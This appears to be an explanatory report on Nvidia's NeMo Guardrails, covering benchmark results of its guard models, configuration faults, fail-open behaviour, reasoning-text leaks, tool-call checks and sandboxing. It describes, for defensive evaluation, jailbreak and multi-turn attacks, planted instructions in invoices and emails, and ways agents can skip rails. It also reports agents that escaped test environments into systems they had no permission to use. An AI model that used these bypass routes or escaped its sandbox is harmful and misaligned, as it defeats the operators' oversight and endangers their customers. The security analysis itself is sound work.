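| Wizwand | Unspecified rails, DeepSeek-V3 | 630 mixed scenarios | 100% | 98.4% | DeepSeek-V3 alone: 98.3% caught, 3.2% blocked |
| Young | Nemotron Safety Guard 8B v3 | Jailbreaks and harmful requests | 44.8% | at most 10.2% | Qwen3Guard-8B: 82.0% caught, at most 8.8% blocked |
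| Abouzaid and colleagues | Jailbreak detector | DAN | 96.4% | not measured | Hybrid defence: 85.7% caught |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Jailbreak detector | AdvBench | 85.6% | not measured | Hybrid defence: 97.3% caught |
| Abouzaid and colleagues | Jailbreak detector | SafeGuard | 21.3% | unclear | Hybrid defence: 90.4% caught |

### Unfamiliar attacks

The weak scores could have several causes, and a bank would respond to each differently. If a guard model fails because its training data lacked similar attacks, retraining should help.

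The jailbreak detector's results fit this explanation well. It detected 96% of attacks from its training data but only 21% of prompt injections, which it was not trained to detect. Other companies' models also do worse on tasks they weren't built for. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested detectors on attacks hidden in documents that an assistant retrieves. Llama Guard 3 1B, Meta's general safety model, caught 43.7% of the attacks and wrongly blocked 45.9% of the harmless texts, which is no better than guessing. A prompt injection classifier from the security company ProtectAI caught 88.8% and wrongly blocked 7.0%.

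To test for the effect directly, Young wrote 145 new prompts, most of which put a harmful request in a plausible professional setting. Nvidia's model classified 64.8% of the older, public prompts correctly but only 24.1% of the new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell further, from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suspects that some models had seen the public prompts in training, but acknowledges that the test can't prove it.

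The drop is smaller than it appears from these figures, because 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, while 135 of the 145 new ones were harmful. The published percentages imply that the drop was still large, with Nvidia's model catching 48% or 49% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 26% of the harmful new ones.

Some of the new prompts are also debatable. One of Young's examples asks what security mechanisms protect against social engineering, or tricking people into giving up information. A new bank employee might well ask that, and many people would consider it a mistake to refuse. Young reports that the people who labelled the prompts agreed closely, but a guard model processes only the words and cannot identify who is asking.

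Nvidia's model missed half of the public prompts, while Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of them. Unfamiliarity can't explain that result. A likelier reason is that most of those prompts were jailbreaks. Nvidia trained this model to recognise harmful subjects and supplies the separate detector for jailbreaks, so Young tested only one of the tools that Nvidia intends developers to use together. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested the full set.

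### Poor configuration

The DeepSeek-V3 result is the clearest sign of a bad set-up. The model wrongly blocked 3.2% of the harmless scenarios when the testers prompted it directly and 98.4% when it ran inside the toolkit, a difference that a developer would have noticed after trying ten ordinary messages. Since the model could evidently tell harmless scenarios from harmful ones, the fault must lie in the rails' prompts or in how the software parsed the model's replies.

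IBM's result is harder to attribute to carelessness, because its researchers used Vicuna to compare the rail with the same model's ordinary refusals. A stronger judge would probably have done better, but the test can't show by how much. The security-log researchers got good results with the unmodified prompts, so the default rails aren't always a poor choice.

Young tested how configuration affects guard models by trying seven prompt templates. The accuracy of Nvidia's model ranged from 54.3% to 61.1%, and its own template gave 60.4%. The accuracy of Google's ShieldGemma-2B varied by more than 20 points. A bank using the wrong template with Nvidia's model could therefore lose a few points of accuracy, but the right one wouldn't have raised the model's score much. Artificial Analysis avoided the problem by using the makers' documented prompts where they existed and publishing every prompt.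 However, its three datasets have been public since 2023 or 2024, and Nvidia has used all of them in its own tests, so the benchmark can't measure how the models handle anything new.

A detector's measured false positive rate can depend more on the tester's choice of harmless messages than on any setting. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection* reports a false positive rate of 69.0% for Meta's PromptGuard on retrieved documents, because manuals are full of instructions that the detector couldn't distinguish from an attacker's. *GuardrailAgent* (2026), which tests a jailbreak defence on ordinary prompts, reports a rate of 0.6%. The two tests may have used different versions of PromptGuard, but that is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference. If a bank read only the second figure and used the detector on its documents, it could find most of its fee schedule blocked.

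### Attackers who can retry

The low scores from IBM, Young, and Abouzaid and colleagues all come from fixed lists of messages that nobody adapted to Nvidia's rails. Repeated attempts therefore can't explain these scores, but a determined attacker could keep retrying, which is a reason to expect the rails to do worse against one.

Wang and colleagues included X-Teaming, an attack in which a team of language-model agents plans a conversation over several turns and revises it according to the replies. With no guardrail, the attack succeeded in 91% of attempts against Llama 3 8B. With 12 of the 13 guardrail set-ups, it succeeded in 85% to 97% of attempts. The success rate was higher with some guardrails than with none, probably because the attack generates new conversations each time.

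The exception was GradientCuff, which inspects the protected model's internal calculations and held X-Teaming's success rate to 64%. It also wrongly blocked 8.3% of ordinary AlpacaEval instructions, the highest rate in the test. A company that rents its model through an API can't use GradientCuff because it has no access to those calculations.

This pattern is to be expected, because a classifier with a low false positive rate must accept nearly everything that looks like an ordinary message. An attacker who can see which messages get through can keep rewording a request until it looks ordinary. The same reasoning applies to Nvidia's guard models, which classify text in much the same way as the ones in the test. But the X-Teaming results are for other companies' guardrails, so they support only a guess about Nvidia's.

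### One layer among several

Nvidia's researchers advise developers to combine rails with the model's own training, so a defender of the toolkit could reasonably object that testing a rail alone doesn't measure how well the combination resists jailbreaks.

Wang and colleagues measured attacks on the model alone and on the model with a guardrail. Against Llama 3 8B alone, the eight kinds of attack other than X-Teaming succeeded 15.2% of the time on average. With the guard model WildGuard checking the user's message, the rate fell to 4.1%. WildGuard missed half of the attacks from one method, DrAttack, but the model refused most of those. This is good evidence that two imperfect layers can work better than either one. X-Teaming was the exception. It got past both layers and succeeded 96% of the time.

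*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) further supports the objection. At a false positive rate of 1%, the paper's monitor caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts but 95.9% of those that produced a harmful answer. Many of the attempts it missed wouldn't have worked. The outside tests of Nvidia's guard models counted every miss as a failure without checking how a protected model would have responded, so they probably understate how much protection a bank would get.

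But extra layers of the same kind can add very little. *GuardrailAgent* checks the user's message, then the model's answer. With one model, the input check caught 93.1% of jailbreaks, and adding the output check raised this to 93.9%, stopping only about one in nine of the attacks the input check had missed.

Adding layers also adds wrongly blocked exchanges. If the input and output checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98², or almost 4%. An output check can make fewer of these mistakes if it is given the customer's question along with the answer. In Wang and colleagues' test, WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% of the OR-Bench prompts when given only the question and fewer than 5% when given the answer too. But the customer has to wait longer, because the check can't start until the model has finished writing.

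## Late 2025 and 2026: a faster engine for checks, and rails for agents

Each extra check can make the customer wait longer, and in 2023 the toolkit's dialogue rules tripled the number of model calls for some questions. In 2026 Nvidia added a second engine, IORails, which runs checks without dialogue rules and can hide much of the delay. Meanwhile, developers were moving from chatbots that only write text to agents that can send email or move money. A check on text can miss the harm an agent does, so Nvidia added checks on tool calls. In September 2026 it also launched a separate product that restricts agents from the outside.

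### Releases since October 2025

Version 0.17, from October 2025, added support for tool calls, which are structured requests in which the model names a function, such as a balance lookup, and supplies its arguments. The application runs the function and returns the result to the model. According to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.17.0*, a copy of the release announcement, the library could now pass these calls to the application and apply rails to both calls and results. Nvidia's *Tools Integration* recommends a "passthrough" setting for this, because the library also sends the model its own requests, and these can go wrong when the model has tools available.

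Version 0.18 followed in November 2025 and added a cache of guard-model verdicts. When the cache is full, it discards the verdicts used least often, according to Nvidia's release notes. A cached verdict applies only to an identical input, so a bank would save a model call only when two customers open with exactly the same question. The cache probably helps topic control less, because its model reads the whole conversation, which rarely repeats after the first message.

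The next large change came in May 2026, when version 0.22 made LangChain optional. LangChain is an open-source library that lets programs call many companies' models in the same way, and until then it was installed along with the toolkit. Many customers had asked Nvidia to depend on it less, according to NewReleases' *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.22.0*. Nvidia wrote its own client for models that accept requests in OpenAI's format, but developers who connect to Anthropic's or Cohere's models in those companies' own formats still need LangChain. Nvidia said most existing configurations would keep working but some needed rewriting.

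The notes for version 0.22 also cover anonymous usage reports, which the library sends unless the developer opts out by setting an environment variable (a setting outside the program) or creating a file with a particular name. Nvidia publishes a list of what the reports include and exclude. A bank with strict rules about outgoing traffic would want to decide whether to opt out before deploying the library.

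### IORails and LLMRails

The original engine, LLMRails, runs every rail as a Colang flow, even when the developer has only switched on a built-in check by name. Each built-in rail comes with a manifest, a file that names the Python function that performs the check and lists the information it needs. IORails reads the manifests at start-up and, when a message arrives, calls the functions directly instead of going through Colang.

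Both engines use the same functions, so according to Nvidia they return the same result for a message. Moving a bank's input and output checks to IORails should therefore speed them up without changing the detection rate.

| | LLMRails | IORails |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in input checks | all 34 | 33 |
| Built-in output checks | all 36 | 29 |
| Colang dialogue | yes | no |
| Retrieval rails | yes | no |
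| Developers' own actions | yes | no |
| Colang version | 1.0 and 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Checks on images | yes | no |
| Built-in validation of tool calls | no | yes |
| Answer generated during input checks | no | yes, without streaming |
| Limit on simultaneous requests | no | yes |

Initially, in version 0.21, IORails ran only the checks that use Nvidia's three guard models and could not handle streaming or reasoning models, according to Nvidia's *Parallel Execution of Input and Output Rails*. Nvidia added support for both in version 0.22 and for most other built-in checks in version 0.24.

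The seven output checks that IORails can't run include the fact-checking and hallucination rails, which need either the retrieved passages or the prompt behind the answer. A bank that wants to compare each answer with its fee schedule therefore has to stay on LLMRails or do the comparison in its own code.

When a developer loads settings through the Python class Guardrails, the library automatically uses IORails if that engine supports all of them. Otherwise it falls back to LLMRails and logs the reason. Dialogue rules, retrieval rails, Colang 2.0 or a model object supplied by the developer will each cause a fallback. Older programs that load LLMRails directly keep using it unless someone changes an environment variable. The toolkit's server also uses LLMRails by default, and Nvidia describes running the server on IORails as an early release that developers should test first.

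The settings file for Ana Ruiz's bank would make the library fall back from IORails to LLMRails because it masks names in retrieved documents. LLMRails would still run ordinary checks, only more slowly. But a fallback can also delay an error. If the bank forgot to install Presidio, the software that finds personal data, IORails would reject the settings at start-up. The library would then fall back to LLMRails, which looks for Presidio only when a message needs it, so the first customer would run into the error. Developers can set the require_iorails option to make the program stop with an error instead of falling back.

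### Hiding the delay of three checks

Suppose a bank's model takes 2 seconds to write an answer, and three input checks take 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 seconds. If the answer takes *g* seconds and check *i* takes *cᵢ*, the customer's wait depends on how the engine schedules them:

| Arrangement | Formula | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Checks one after another, then the answer | *g* + Σ*cᵢ* | 2.6 s |
| Checks in parallel, then the answer | *g* + max(*cᵢ*) | 2.3 s |
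| Answer generated during parallel checks | max(*g*, max(*cᵢ*)) | 2.0 s |

Both engines can run checks in parallel, but only IORails can produce the last result, using a method Nvidia calls speculative generation. According to Nvidia's *Guardrails Configuration*, the engine sends the customer's message to the checks and the main model at the same time, and holds back any answer until the checks have finished. Output checks still have to wait for the full answer, so an output check of 0.3 seconds would add 0.3 seconds to each of the three results.

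In this example, speculative generation keeps the input checks from adding any delay, even if they run one after another, because together they take only 0.6 seconds. Running them in parallel as well would still let the bank refuse a harmful message sooner.

The drawback of speculative generation is that the bank pays for answers it never uses. The main model starts answering before the input checks finish, so it processes even the messages those checks would otherwise have kept from reaching it. If the 0.3-second check blocks a message, the engine cancels the request about 15% of the way through the model's 2 seconds. If the checks take longer than the model and then block the message, the bank pays for a complete answer that it discards.

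Nvidia uses the example of an application in which 2% of requests are unsafe. At that rate, a bank that receives 100,000 messages a day would pay for up to 2,000 discarded answers, most of them incomplete. Customers would wait 0.3 seconds less for each of the other 98,000 answers than with parallel checks alone. Most banks would probably accept that, but less readily if the checks also blocked many harmless messages, because the bank would pay for those discarded answers too.

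Speculative generation also weakens any check meant to keep information away from the model. Suppose the bank rents its model from another company and uses a rail that blocks messages containing card numbers. By the time the rail finds a card number, the engine has already sent it to that company. The engine turns speculative generation off whenever an input rail rewrites the message, which prevents this problem for rails that mask data. It doesn't do so for a rail that only detects and blocks the number, so the bank would have to leave speculative generation off itself.

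Rails that rewrite text also prevent IORails from running checks in parallel, because each later check needs the rewritten version. Ana's bank masks names and email addresses, so it would get neither saving even after removing its retrieval rail. LLMRails allows parallel checks alongside masking, but Nvidia warns that the result can then depend on which rail finishes first.

Many chat services avoid a long wait by streaming the answer, or showing it while the model is still writing it. Speculative generation doesn't work with streaming, so IORails runs the input checks first when an answer is streamed. Streaming also makes output checks harder to apply. The library checks the answer in chunks, and if a setting called stream_first is on, it sends each chunk to the customer before checking it. Nvidia's sample configuration for parallel checks turns this setting on. The customer sees words sooner,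 but a check that finds an invented fee can only cut off the rest of the answer.

### Failing open and failing closed

A check may not produce a result because an outside service is down, a program crashes, or a guard model returns output that the software can't read. Letting the unchecked messages through (failing open) keeps the service running for harmless customers, while blocking those messages (failing closed) prevents an error from becoming a way around the rail.

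Before version 0.24.0, the library could let content through without warning when it couldn't read a guard model's reply or when its check-only service couldn't run the requested rails. According to Nvidia, the library now reports an unreadable reply as an error, and the service rejects requests it can't check.

If the library lets a message through whenever the guard model's reply is unreadable, it limits how many harmful messages the model can catch. When a share *u* of the replies to harmful messages is unreadable, the detection rate can't exceed 1 − *u*, however accurate the remaining verdicts are. In Young's test, Nvidia's guard model answered requests instead of classifying them 13.6% of the time. At that rate, a bank that receives 1,000 harmful messages a day could let up to 136 of them through without a verdict.

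Failing closed would stop those 136 messages, but if the model failed as often on harmless messages, the bank would also block about 13,500 of its 99,000 harmless ones. The real number would probably be much lower, since most of Young's prompts were harmful and many were jailbreaks. Still, a bank that upgrades may see more refusals at first, because failures that used to look like passes now block messages. The bank can reduce these refusals by repairing or replacing the guard model. Returning to the old behaviour would only hide the failures again, including any that attackers cause on purpose.

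A bank that ran an earlier version can't assume that every pass in its records came from a working check. If it kept the guard model's replies, it can search for those without a verdict and have staff review the corresponding messages. If it kept only the final results, it can't tell which passes came from a working check. Detection rates measured on the old version could also change after an upgrade, so the bank would need to repeat its tests.

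Upgrading to version 0.24.0 takes some work because checks must return an explicit decision to allow, block or change the text. Previously, a check could return a number or a true-or-false value, and the library inferred whether to block. The old setting for interpreting values other than an explicit decision now causes an error.

IORails now distinguishes between a blocked message and a failed rail. If a rail blocks a message, the customer gets a refusal. If the rail fails, the engine still stops the exchange, but it returns an internal-error message or passes on the error from the outside service so the bank's software can try again. When too many requests arrive, IORails rejects some of them with an overload error. These responses protect the bank only if its application handles them correctly. If a programmer handles an overload error by sending the message straight to the model, the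 system fails open because the message skips the rails.

### Reasoning text that the output rails miss

The reasoning a model writes before its answer can contain things the answer leaves out. Suppose a customer asks how people get forged payslips past the bank's loan checks. The model might list several methods in its reasoning, conclude that they would help a fraudster, and then refuse. The refusal passes the output check, but the reasoning still contains the methods.

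Nvidia's first remedy, in version 0.14, was a setting that applied the output rails to the reasoning text as well as the answer. Version 0.18 added a separate event for the reasoning, called BotThinking, which occurs just before the answer's event. A developer can write a Colang rule that waits for BotThinking and checks the reasoning text. Version 0.18 also moved the reasoning out of the answer and into its own field, according to *github NVIDIA-NeMo/Guardrails v0.18.0*.

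Without such a rule, the reasoning bypasses the output rails on both engines. IORails doesn't run Colang rules, so a bank that uses it and wants to check the reasoning has to do so in its own application.

IORails' default settings could also expose the unchecked text. If the developer requests an answer without passing any options, the engine returns the reasoning and the answer as one piece of text. A website that displayed it unchanged would show the customer the methods as well as the refusal. Passing options makes the engine return the reasoning and the answer separately.

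Checking the reasoning could also cause more mistaken blocks. A model helping a fraud victim may describe the fraud in detail while working out what to advise, and a content-safety check could mistake that description for advice on committing fraud. If nobody outside the bank sees the reasoning, recording it for investigations may be more useful than blocking answers because of it.

### Checking what an agent does

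The forged-payslip request looks suspicious, but many harmful actions by agents begin with ordinary business language. Rubrik Zero Labs' *Execution Guardrails for LLMs*, a post from a data-security company, describes a fraudulent invoice that an agent reads while handling payments. Meta's Llama Guard classifies the text as safe because it contains no jailbreak, abuse or malicious code, but the harm occurs when the agent pays the invoice.

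Rubrik's demonstration uses version 0.21 of the toolkit and adds an execution rail that checks a tool call after the model decides to make it and before the tool runs. The demonstration is a single constructed example from a company that sells security products, so it can't show how often such a rail works. The explanation of why the text check missed the invoice is convincing, though, because a genuine supplier could have written the same words.

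On LLMRails, developers have to write execution rails themselves. IORails has built-in checks, which Nvidia's *Tool Calling* describes in detail. They start with the list of tools that the application gives the model. For each tool, the developer writes a schema, a formal description of the arguments it accepts. A bank might define a transfer tool like this:

```json
{
  "name": "transfer_money",
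  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to_account": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number", "maximum": 500}
    },
    "required": ["to_account", "amount"]
  }
}
```

When the model proposes a tool call, IORails checks that the tool is on the list and that the arguments fit the schema. It would block a call to an undeclared tool that closes accounts, a transfer with no amount, and a transfer of $5,000. Ordinary code runs these checks without calling a model, so they add very little delay and always give the same result for the same call.

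A transfer of $400 to a thief's account would pass, because the account number is text and the amount is below the limit. The check only confirms that the model filled in the transfer request correctly. The bank's payment system still has to determine whether the customer may send money to that account.

A second check examines the results that the application sends back to the model. Each result has to match an earlier call, name the right tool and have the right structure. The check does not look for harmful content or planted instructions. If the agent fetches an email with instructions to forward a customer's statement to a stranger, the email passes if its format is correct. The check also can't prove that a result is genuine, because the application resends the whole conversation each time and the engine only compares the parts with one another.

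Arguments can also carry harmful text. Suppose an agent uses an email tool to send a customer a threatening letter about an overdue loan. The letter is an argument in the tool call, and if the model writes nothing else, IORails skips the text output rails. The schema check would confirm that the letter is a string of characters and let it through.

By late November 2026, after the release of version 0.25.0, Nvidia's documentation also described three checks that developers can attach to individual tools. The first searches the arguments or the result for a text pattern, and the second applies a short logical expression, such as a limit on an amount. The third uses a language model to judge whether the call or result is safe. It could catch the threatening letter or the planted instruction, but it has the same weaknesses as any self-check.

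According to Nvidia's instructions for the original tool checks, misspelling the name of a check makes the library fall back to LLMRails, which runs none of them. The agent keeps working without the protection, and the only sign is a warning in the log. With the newer per-tool checks, the library refuses to start instead of falling back. The newer documentation also uses different section names in the settings file, so a bank that upgrades should test that the library blocks a forbidden call from its agent.

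### The Open Agent Safety Platform

On 28 September 2026 Nvidia announced the Open Agent Safety Platform, which combines software and a hardware design for controlling agents. According to Nvidia's news release, as carried by Targeted News Service, the platform "consists of" OpenShell, which is open-source software, and a reference design called Sentry. NeMo Guardrails is not a component, though the two are easy to confuse because both are open Nvidia products for AI safety and some news coverage loosely described the platform as a bundle of tools.

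OpenShell runs each agent in a sandbox that limits it to the files, programs and network addresses its operator has allowed. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a separate Nvidia processor that handles network traffic. Nvidia (2026) explains in a technical post for the launch that this processor sits on the machine's only path to the model in its Vera Rubin systems. It can therefore monitor and block an agent's traffic even if the agent has taken control of the main computer.

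Nvidia presented the platform as a response to several incidents that summer in which agents escaped from test environments and entered systems they had no permission to use. *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents* (Wheatley, 2026) reports Nvidia's argument that the incidents show how easily agents can get around guardrails in the application layer, where NeMo Guardrails usually runs.

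Nvidia's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* explains that prompts, a model's training and the software that directs an agent influence what the agent tries to do, while its environment determines what it can do. If an agent can choose whether to call a security check, or can edit the software that contains it, the check isn't reliable. A sandbox that blocks every unlisted network address works even if the agent doesn't cooperate, and it doesn't rely on a model to judge the agent's intentions.

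The incidents are better evidence for that general principle than for any estimate of how often rails fail. Nvidia notes that the agents were working on long tasks with reduced safeguards, which is very different from a bank's assistant looking up account balances. The incidents also weren't tests of NeMo Guardrails.

How far the objection applies depends on where a bank puts the toolkit. If the agent's own program calls the library, an agent that can write and run code might skip the rails by sending a request straight to the model. If every request has to go through a separate guardrails service, as in Red Hat's banking example, the agent can't skip the check. The verdict may still be wrong when it comes from a language model or a trained classifier. Nvidia recommends using such uncertain signals only to reduce an agent's permissions. Under that rule, a rail could stop a suspicious transfer,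 but passing the rail would not be enough to authorise a transfer.

A sandbox has the opposite weakness. It can stop the bank's agent from sending customer records to an unknown address, but if the agent has permission to use the payment system, the sandbox alone can't distinguish a proper $400 transfer from a fraudulent one. It also won't stop the agent from quoting an invented overdraft fee, because the agent is meant to answer customers. Nvidia accepts that agents need controls on both behaviour and infrastructure. Its *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, from July 2026, lists guardrails alongside identity, permissions, logs and evaluation as parts of a safe agent.

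Nvidia also sells the hardware that Sentry needs, so it has a commercial reason to argue that software alone isn't enough. OpenShell is less restrictive and runs on other companies' processors as well as Nvidia's. In December 2026 Nvidia named IBM, ServiceNow and Palantir among the companies that had adopted it.

Victor Wieczorek of the security firm GuidePoint welcomed the platform but acknowledged that many businesses might not benefit immediately (Alspach, 2026, *Nvidia Has The Right Idea On Advancing AI Agent Security*). For example, a bank that rents its model through an API could run its agent inside OpenShell, but it couldn't put a BlueField processor in front of a model on another company's computers.
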